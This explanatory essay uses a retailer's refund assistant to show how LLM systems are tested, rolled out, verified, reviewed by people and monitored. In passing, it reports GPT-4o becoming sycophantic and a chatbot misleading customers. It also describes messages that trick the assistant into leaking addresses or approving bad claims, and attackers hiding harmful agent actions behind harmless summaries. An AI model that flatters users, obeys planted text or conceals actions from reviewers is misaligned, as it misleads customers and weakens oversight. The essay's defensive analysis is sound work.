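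| Version | Date in its name | Notice | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |

These four versions last 14 to 21 months from the dates in their names. Users of GPT-4.1 received three months' notice, half of OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models. A company that gets 60 days' notice has little time to spare if it is among the 36% whose swap took more than a month. It would do better to start testing a successor as soon as one appears than to wait for the notice.

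A date in a model's name does not always guarantee a fixed version, either. In a Google developer forum thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a customer suspected that a dated release of Gemini had started to behave like a later one. The reply was that requests for it now went to the later model. Providers usually reserve the right to change preview models, so the retailer should avoid building on them and check the terms instead of relying on the name.

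Even when a team pins the model, the rest of the system can change. Serving faults can affect a pinned version, as they did Opus 4.1. Providers can also withdraw settings and testing tools. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting, so a team that used one to make replies more repeatable has to find another way. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals service and directed users to another product. A team that keeps its cases, grades and old replies in ordinary files can move them to another tool.

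A company can avoid having a model withdrawn by running a downloadable one on its own machines. It then has to maintain the serving software, and can introduce faults in it. OpenAI also offers some customers dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date.

### Regression suites

A regression suite is a test set that the team reruns after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. A suite of that size catches a collapse like Qwen 2.5's but will often miss a drop of two or three points, so the team also needs a larger set for important releases.

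Chishti and colleagues propose that a team first write down what the application must do, such as "every tool request must be valid", and then group the test cases by the kind of damage a failure would cause. The team then blocks any release that scores below the minimum for any group, even if its overall score is high. In their example of a coding assistant, complex database code must pass more than 95% of the time, every output must have the right format, and there must be no security violations.

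The refund assistant shows why the groups matter. Suppose 50 of its 500 test cases are claims from marketplace customers, and ten of these pass on the old version but fail on the new one. The overall score falls by only two points, but one in five marketplace customers would now get a wrong decision.

Strict minimums, however, can block a release that is no worse than the current one. An assistant that gets the format right 999 times in 1,000 still has a 39% chance of at least one format error in 500 cases, so a rule that requires perfection would block many such releases. People tend to rerun the test until it passes, which makes the rule worthless. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that their own thresholds were intuitive and leave open how to set them. One workable approach is to require perfection only where code can enforce it, for instance by rejecting a badly formed tool request and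 having the model try again, and elsewhere to compare the new version with the old one on the same cases.

A regression suite also detects only the faults it tests for. OpenAI had a broad range of evaluations in April 2025 but none for sycophancy. After each incident, the team should add test cases that reproduce the conditions that caused it and would have caught it. For Claude Code's memory bug, the test needs a session that sits idle for more than an hour and then continues for several turns.

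### Gradual rollout and rollback

In a gradual rollout, a new version first serves a small share of users, and the team increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the retailer gives a new version 5% of its traffic for a week, or about 1,170 requests. If the failure rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, the new version will cause about 117 failures, about 58 more than the old version would have. Giving it all the traffic at once would have caused about 1,170 extra failures that week.

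A gradual rollout limits the damage even if nobody knows in advance what to test for, but somebody still has to notice the failures. When Anthropic's servers developed faults in 2025, the company was already releasing changes to small groups first, but its checks missed the faults. A rollout also has to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o update within about a day of starting it, and the problem became clear over the following two days. Anthropic has since promised "soak periods" for changes that might make Claude Code less capable, when it will watch a change for a while before releasing it more widely. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have, because a trial on a different version can miss faults that customers encounter.

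Rollback means returning to the earlier version. It works well for faults in replies and less well for faults in actions. The retailer can restore last week's assistant in minutes, but it can't easily recover refunds that the new one has already paid.

The earlier version also has to be available. The team must have saved the instructions, harness code and settings that went with the old model, as well as its name. If the returns policy has changed since then, using last week's instructions with this week's policy creates another combination that nobody has tested. Since 30 November 2026, a company that has moved off Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own platforms can't go back to it.

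### How much to retest

No standard sets the amount of retesting, but the cases above suggest a rough scale.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A document, such as the returns policy | Every case that depends on it, with new expected answers, and a few that don't |
| Instructions or a default setting | The full test set, with a separate score for each type of request |
| A tool or other harness code | Ordinary software tests and the full set, plus long and interrupted conversations |
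| The model | The full set several times and the model judge's error rates, followed by a gradual rollout |
| Nothing that the team knows of | A small fixed set every night |
| The customers or what they ask for | A fresh sample of live requests |

Even a one-line change to the instructions warrants a full test, because the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system instructions. A smaller test is enough for the first row because a change of policy affects a known group of cases. Getting the expected answers right for those cases matters more than the number of cases, since an assistant that correctly applies a new 60-day limit will fail every test that still expects 30.

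The nightly test is for faults on the provider's side. Its alarm should rarely go off by mistake, because a 5% chance of a false alarm each night would produce about 18 a year. If the team acts only after alarms on two nights in a row, and the results are independent, it can expect about one false alarm a year. The team would then notice a real fault a day later, and a small nightly set will still miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. To find faults that rare, the retailer depends on complaints and other monitoring after release.

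Grading is likely to cost more than running the tests, and few teams can spare 42 hours of expert time after every edit. If the team has saved the old version's replies and grades, code and a model judge can grade the new replies, and experts can read only those whose result has changed. If 5% have changed, experts would read 25 replies, which takes about two hours. They should also read a random sample of the other replies, because a judge that missed a mistake in the old version will probably miss it again in the new one.

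## Why can such a system not be proved correct?

The retailer can retest its refund assistant many times, but it will learn only how the assistant handles the requests in the tests. A proof would cover every request a customer could send, including ones nobody has thought of. Engineers already prove some properties of software, and in 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of some famous mathematical conjectures. Nobody can yet prove that the refund assistant as a whole works as intended, although some useful statements about it are easy to prove.

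### What a proof needs

A proof needs a formal specification, which states the property to be proved in mathematics or code so that nobody has to interpret it. It also needs a mathematical model of the system and of any surroundings that affect the property, and a method that can check the model against the specification in a reasonable time.

The rule "never refund more than the order total" meets all three requirements. It can be written as R ≤ T, where T is the amount the customer paid and R is the amount already refunded on that order. Suppose the payment code pays a refund of amount a only if a is positive and R + a ≤ T, and then adds a to R. R starts at zero and no payment can take it above T, so the rule holds after any number of payments, whatever the language model outputs.

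Writing the rule out exposes a mistake that a tester could miss. If the code checked only that no single payment exceeds T, the assistant could refund the same kettle twice. The proof also depends on assumptions that somebody must confirm, such as that the code handles one payment per order at a time. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together and the code reads R for both before updating it, both could go through.

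"Refund fairly under the policy" fails the first requirement because it doesn't settle every disputed case, such as the parcel left in the rain, as a formal version would have to. Even with a formal version, the assistant would not have all the facts. Two customers could send the same message and the same photograph of a cracked kettle, when one received it broken and the other dropped it. If the assistant sees nothing else, it has no basis for treating them differently, so it can't reliably decide both correctly.

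The retailer could replace fairness with a narrower rule, such as approving any claim under 50 that arrives within 30 days with a photograph attached. Engineers could prove that code follows this rule, but the proof would not show that the rule is fair.

The second requirement is also a problem because the retailer rents its language model and doesn't have the weights, so it has no mathematical description of the model. The provider has the weights, but the assistant's replies also depend on the retailer's documents, the serving software and the customer.

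### What researchers can prove about neural networks

Proofs about neural networks usually concern a much simpler property called local robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines it for a network that sorts inputs into classes. If the network classifies an input x₀ correctly, it must give the same class to every input within a distance ε of x₀. For a photograph, that might mean every version in which each pixel is slightly lighter or darker. A verifier searches this region for a counterexample, an input that gets a different class, and proves the property if it can show that none exists.

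The difficulty comes from the network's units. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Once a verifier fixes which ReLUs are on, the rest of the network is linear, and standard methods can check it quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may end up trying all of them.

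Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed counterexample works, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network. The proof converts a standard logic problem, deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, into a question about a network. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every logic problem of this kind quickly.

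NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real cases are easier. Katz and colleagues delayed deciding whether each ReLU is on or off as long as possible, and found that they could often ignore most of the ReLUs. They tested 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict when the other aircraft was far enough away. Some of the original checks on these networks took days or never finished. In a 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about the networks, with a limit of under two minutes per question.

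In principle, a computer could verify a fixed network with finitely many possible inputs by trying every one. The same is true of an agent with a limit on its turns and on the length of its text, because it is also finite. In practice, there are far too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens. People sometimes argue that verification is impossible because of undecidability, the result that no single method can answer certain questions about every possible program, but that result doesn't rule out verifying one fixed, finite system.

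Verifiers save time by calculating bounds on a network's output instead of exact values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A simple method that treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated gives a range of −4 to 4, which contains every possible value but is twice as wide as necessary. If the property requires the sum to be below 3, the simple method can't prove this, even though it is true. Over many layers, the excess width can grow until the bounds are useless. The verifier can then split the problem into smaller parts, but this brings back the exponential number of cases.

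### The largest networks verified by 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on a range of networks. The largest network whose size it gives is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Outside the competition, *Veriphi* (2026) applied verification to a network of similar size that plans logistics for Airbus. The competition results in the table are from the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

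| Network | Size | Changes allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million parameters | From one pixel value to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 properties proved |
| Airbus logistics | 105.8 million parameters | 5% in the details of the problem | 4 of 10 proved |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | A small change to every pixel | 123 of 200 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Under 2 million parameters | Small to moderate changes to every pixel | None of 45 proved, 36 counterexamples |

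A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool proved every property it tried on the largest network and none on the traffic-sign classifiers, which have less than a fiftieth as many parameters. Most of those failures were unavoidable because at least 36 of the 45 traffic-sign properties were false.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision transformers, but the test's designers warn that it may not expose false proofs. In other parts of the competition, ten of the tool's answers were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Even a correct verifier usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers, so a proof can fail for an input very close to the boundary between two classes.

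Language models are built from transformers, which multiply many changing quantities together and are harder to bound than ReLUs. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. They worked with small models that classify the sentiment of a sentence, and tried to prove that the classification stays the same when the numbers representing some of the words change slightly. This property may cover some synonyms, but not a customer who explains the whole problem differently.

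One test in the competition is closer to what a chatbot does, because its networks classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, turned each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them. The verifier then had to show that the network gives every point in the box the right class. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But each network has only 128 hidden units, and the proofs don't cover the language model that turned the sentences into numbers. A real paraphrase could also fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it might not match any sentence.

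DeepSeek-V3, a language model that anyone can download, has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the image classifier in the table. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes another route, relating transformers to simpler mathematical machines from formal language theory. Better methods will probably extend proofs to larger models, but a proof of local robustness would still be of limited use to the retailer, because even an assistant that refuses every request is perfectly robust.

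### A guarantee that holds on average

Statistical guarantees require much less than a proof does, because they treat the model as a black box. They include the bounds on failure rates that come from testing, and conformal methods, which can turn an unreliable confidence score into a rule for when to involve a person.

Suppose the assistant gives each decision a confidence score, and the retailer wants staff to see at least 90% of its mistakes before any money moves. The team has 25 mistakes from its 500 test cases and ranks them from lowest confidence to highest. If the next mistake is like the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 26 positions: below all 25 scores, between two neighboring scores, or above them all. So the chance that its score is no higher than the k-th lowest is at least k/26.

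In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the team needs

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here 26 × 0.9 is 23.4, which rounds up to k = 24. The assistant passes a request to staff whenever its confidence is at or below the 24th lowest score among the 25 mistakes. On average, this catches at least 24 of every 26 mistakes, or about 92%. If the assistant makes 5,000 mistakes a month, about 385 still get through.

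This needs no assumption about how the language model works or whether its confidence scores are accurate. But if the scores are poor, staff must review many more requests. If 40% of correct decisions also score at or below the threshold, staff must review about 42,600 requests a month to catch 4,600 mistakes. If the scores are unrelated to whether decisions are correct, staff must review 92% of all requests.

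The promise also holds only on average across all the sets of 25 mistakes that the team might have collected, and the team has only one. There is about a 27% chance that its threshold catches fewer than 90% of future mistakes, and a 5% chance that it catches fewer than about 82%. More mistakes in the calibration set would narrow this range. To promise 99%, the team would need at least 99 mistakes, which means testing about 2,000 cases at the current failure rate.

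The promise also does not apply to each type of customer separately. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 monthly mistakes involve marketplace customers. The threshold could catch only 68% of those mistakes and 95% of the rest, and still catch 92% overall.

All of this depends on future mistakes resembling earlier ones. Customers might discover a sentence that makes the assistant approve bad claims with very high confidence. If 2,000 extra bad claims a month used it, their scores would be above the threshold and staff would see none of them. The assistant would then make 7,000 mistakes a month, staff would still catch about 4,600, and the share caught would fall from 92% to 66%. The original calculation would not reveal the change. The team would have to keep checking a random sample of high-confidence decisions and set a new threshold when those decisions get worse. A new model or new instructions would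 also require a new threshold.

### Must a language model make mistakes?

Some writers go further and argue that language models will always make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result often quoted in support of this claim, but the result has an important exception.

The result concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to make them useful assistants. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the training data and half are plausible errors picked at random. A base model can take this quiz even though nobody trained it to. The examiner counts a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

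error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training data.

The factor of 2 appears because errors make up only half the quiz. An error that the model misclassifies as valid accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If a well-calibrated model gives a valid statement too little probability, it also writes more errors, because the missing probability has to go to other statements below the cut-off, and most of those are errors.

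Birthdays are a good example, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The two valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If a calibrated model misjudges 10% of the statements in the quiz, at least about 19.5% of the answers it writes itself will be wrong. This holds even if the training data contain no errors, because nothing else about a person reveals their birthday. Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which linked the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

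A model can escape this bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never makes anything up, and the bound allows this because the system no longer matches the probabilities in its training data, so δ is large. Training a base model to be an assistant can also move it away from those probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the refund assistant must give false answers. However, an assistant that avoids mistakes by passing every request to staff does none of the work itself.

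Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing partly because tests reward it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a wild guess is worth making. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth

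p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points for 90%.

The retailer's own test could have the same flaw. Here are two invented versions of the assistant on its 500 cases.

| | Right | Wrong | Passed to staff | Usual score | Score with a 9-point penalty |
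|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 475 | 25 | 0 | 475 | 250 |
| Version B | 465 | 5 | 30 | 465 | 420 |

A team that looks only at the pass rate would choose Version A, which makes five times as many mistakes.

### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

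| Model and setting, autumn 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

The first figure comes from the firm's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the others from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort, so the figure may depend on the effort setting as well as the model. The range from 4% to 59% shows that leading models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer, which supports Kalai and colleagues' view that frequent guessing is avoidable.

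A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all questions. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half the rest is wrong on 10% of all questions. One that answers 20% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest is wrong on only about 3%, but it leaves 77% unanswered. The retailer needs to measure both the wrong and unanswered shares on its own requests, because a model that declines obscure questions may still give wrong answers about a returns policy.

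### Answers that a program can check

A model's error rate matters much less if a program can reject every wrong answer. The clearest examples are now in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

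Nobody has to prove anything about the language models that wrote these proofs, because Lean checks the proofs themselves. Even if a model failed 999 times in 1,000, Lean would reject the failed attempts. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, because Lean can't check that.

The same method works for code with a formal specification, and it carries the same risk. If an engineer requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The engineer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

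Few companies verify their code in this way, mainly because writing the proofs takes so much expert time. *From Scientific Texts to Verifiable Code* (2025) found that asking a language model for such proofs produced none that passed a checker, and reported that specialised systems barely managed programs with a single loop. It proposed that models should eventually write the proofs while people check only the specifications. Less than two years later, models were writing proofs of major conjectures. Proofs about ordinary business software pose different difficulties, such as messy interfaces to other systems, but I expect the effort they require to fall quickly too. Deciding what to prove will then be a larger share of the work.

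For the refund assistant, the dividing line runs between different parts of the same reply.

| Statement | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| Refunds on an order never exceed its total | Yes, engineers can prove it from the payment code |
| Every quoted sentence appears in the current policy | Yes, by comparing each reply with the policy |
| The quoted sentence applies to this customer | Only where the policy and the facts are in a form that code can read |
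| The customer is telling the truth about the kettle | No |

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems. Their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier might check each of the system's plans before anyone carries it out, much as Lean checks each proof, so nobody would need to understand the network that wrote the plan.

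Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that, above a certain level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, rather than others having to show that it is unsafe. Operators of critical infrastructure already have to meet high safety standards, and some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model accurately. For instance, a proof that a plan is harmless to human health is only as good as its description of the human body.

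Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything, as long as it leaves out nothing that could happen. The proof about refund totals uses such a model. It assumes that customers may write anything, so no surprising message can break it. This works because the property depends only on a few numbers in the payment system. Fairness, however, depends on what happened to the kettle, and if the model allowed for every possibility there, the verifier could not approve any claim. The proposal looks strongest for harms that have to pass through a narrow, well-understood channel, such as a payment system or the controls of a power station, and weakest for harms that can arise from conversation, such as bad advice or manipulation.

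Progress since 2024 has been uneven. The British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. AI systems have become far better at writing proofs, which helps with the verifier, but there has been no comparable success with world models or specifications for open-ended tasks.

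## What assurance can design, review and monitoring give?

Nobody can prove that the refund assistant decides fairly, but engineers can limit the damage from bad decisions, mainly by preventing the model's text from triggering actions on its own. In an example from *RADE*, a framework for deploying language models (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), an assistant may draft the explanation of a refund but may not issue the money without a separate check. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends that companies define an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, but give it no more access than they would give an untrusted account.

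### Four limits around the refund assistant

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The assistant can't move money | False statements to customers |
| Spending cap in code | Automatic payments never exceed the cap | Wrong payments below the cap, and wrong refusals |
| Human approval above a threshold | No large refund goes out until a person approves it | Whether that person notices a mistake |
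| Reversible payments | Staff can cancel a refund during a waiting period | Mistakes that nobody notices in time |

These guarantees hold whatever the model writes, as long as the code is correct and the assistant has no other route to the payment system.

With read-only access, the assistant can look up an order and recommend a refund, but its account has no permission to pay. It can still mislead customers, as Air Canada's chatbot did. Limiting what it can read also helps. If the harness takes the customer's identity from the login and lets the model search only that customer's orders, the model can't look up a stranger's address, even if a message tricks it into trying. This gives much stronger assurance than 500 test cases without a leak, which left up to 600 leaks a month possible. But addresses can still leak if someone else has logged in as the customer, or if the assistant can also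 search old conversations that contain them.

A spending cap puts a ceiling on the monthly loss. Suppose the assistant normally pays 60,000 refunds a month, averaging $30 each, for a total of $1.8 million. A limit of $50 per automatic refund isn't enough, because 100,000 refunds of $50 would cost $5 million. So the engineers also limit automatic refunds to $80,000 a day, a third more than the usual $60,000, to leave room for busy days. The most the assistant can pay in a 30-day month is then

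30 × $80,000 = $2.4 million

This is far more than the retailer should expect to lose. If 2,000 of the assistant's 5,000 monthly failures are wrong payments of $30 each, the retailer loses $60,000 a month. It can't set the cap much lower without blocking legitimate refunds, so the cap protects it from very large losses but not from everyday mistakes.

The ceiling falls if somebody notices the problem and stops the system. If that takes t days, and the payment system holds every refund for h days before the money leaves, the retailer can lose at most

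daily cap × (t − h)

or nothing if t is no longer than h. Without a hold, a fault that lasts a week could cost $560,000. With a three-day hold, the most it could cost is $320,000, because staff can cancel the refunds still waiting. The price is that honest customers wait three days longer for their money. A hold also does nothing for a customer who has already read a wrong refusal and thrown the kettle away.

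### How well do people catch mistakes?

Companies often leave the final decision to a person. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for electricity grid planning, while engineers make the decisions. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 agents to help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves.

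Approval guarantees only that a person agreed, so the protection it gives depends on how many mistakes people catch. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

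An automated check blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had refused only six (about 5%), so people did worst on the commands that the software missed. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated check the default. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and an engineer may look harder at a command that could delete the company's database. But Anthropic also found that real users approve 97% of such requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people look more closely at a few large decisions than at many small ones. They may also reject more plans because a plan is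 more a matter of taste.

People find mistakes more easily when the mistakes cause a visible failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed its checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily noticed the failed checks but often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident. They ran general checks that couldn't reveal the fault, or misread the evidence when they had it. A wrong refund is usually a silent fault, because the payment goes through, the message reads well, and the reviewer sees no error.

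Showing reviewers more of an agent's work may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that browses the web. On one task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, the agent and its supervisor got the answer wrong in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study of the display, 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they became more confident in the answers whose errors they missed. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy.

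Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with none.

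These experiments involve code, web searches and X-rays, and a refund is simpler to check than any of them. The retailer's reviewers might catch most mistakes. But the economics of review depend heavily on the answer. Suppose that a check takes three minutes of staff time and costs $1.50, and that 5% of the proposed refunds are wrong. If reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, a check pays for itself only on refunds larger than

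$1.50 / (0.05 × c)

That is about $33 if reviewers catch 90% of mistakes, and about $220 if they catch 13.6%, as the testers did. The sum leaves out harms that can't sensibly be priced, such as revealing where somebody lives. For those, Abbas and colleagues set a hard limit on how often the harm may occur, regardless of any money saved elsewhere.

### Making approval work

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that AI companies now report approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirming actions that they stop reading. Anthropic and Perplexity both raised it in evidence to the US government, and Microsoft argued for asking people to review only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

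Sending people fewer cases works only if the system can pick the ones that need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the retailer's volume, the difference would be 9,600 reviews a month, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss a large part of the cost.

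The retailer can measure its reviewers much as Anthropic did. Each month, it adds 100 refunds that it knows to be wrong to the approval queue and counts how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 80, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The planted cases may also keep reviewers alert, because otherwise 19 of every 20 refunds they see are fine. For the largest claims, reviewers can decide before they see the assistant's recommendation, which takes longer but prevents them from simply agreeing with it.

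Reviewers also need practice to keep their skills. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee fast automated work may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. If the assistant handles every ordinary refund for two years, staff hired in that time will never have decided one themselves. The random audits described below help because staff have to decide those cases from scratch.

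### What monitoring finds, and how long it takes

Approval covers only the large refunds. For the rest, the retailer depends on noticing problems afterwards. A random audit gives an unbiased estimate of how often the assistant fails. Suppose each month experienced staff make their own decisions on 500 randomly chosen live requests, without seeing the assistant's answers. By the rule of three, the rarer a fault is, the longer this audit takes to reveal it.

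| Requests affected | Customers affected each month | Months of audits for a 95% chance of finding one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 60 |

In every row, about 600 customers have suffered from the fault by the time the audit has a 95% chance of finding a case. This is because a rarer fault takes longer to find but harms fewer people each month. The number depends only on how much of the traffic the staff check:

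3 × 100,000 / 500 = 600

Doubling the audit to 1,000 requests would halve that figure to 300. The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every mistake they see and that one case is enough to reveal the pattern behind it. In practice, a single odd refund among 500 requests may look like an isolated mistake.

Complaints can reveal some rare faults much sooner than audits. If a fault makes the system wrongly refuse one customer in 10,000, and 30% of those customers complain, the retailer has a 97% chance of receiving at least one complaint in the first month, compared with the five years of audits in the table. Someone still has to read the complaint and realise that it isn't a one-off.

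People complain mostly about mistakes they can see and that hurt them. A customer who wrongly receives $40 will not write in, nor will one who believes a false explanation of the policy. Suppose a retailer's assistant wrongly refuses 2,000 payments and wrongly makes another 2,000 in a month. The retailer might receive 600 complaints about the refusals and none about the payments. A team that relied only on complaints would keep making the assistant more generous, and complaints would fall each time. OpenAI had a similar problem when thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

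Code can check all the traffic instead of 0.5% of it, but it finds only the kinds of faults that somebody has already thought of. For instance, it can compare each outgoing message with the customer's record and block any message containing an address that isn't theirs. It can also raise an alarm if refunds in one hour are three times the usual number.

To calculate a failure rate, a team also needs to know how many requests its system handled. Pan, Hong and Xie point out that public collections of AI incidents are useful for studying causes but can't give failure rates, because nobody recorded how much the systems were used. They illustrate the calculation with disengagements, the occasions when a test car in California left autonomous mode, between December 2017 and November 2019. Cruise's rate per mile fell by about 7% a month, a clear improvement. Waymo's fell by about 2% a month, which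 seemed to be weak evidence of progress when the researchers treated the events as independent. But Waymo's monthly counts varied more than independent events would, and after allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from no change.

The retailer's failures will also come in clusters. One outdated policy document can cause forty wrong replies in an afternoon, so the difference between a good week and a bad one may be a single fault. If the team records the cause of each failure, along with the version of the model and instructions, it can count faults as well as wrong replies.

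### Writing down the argument

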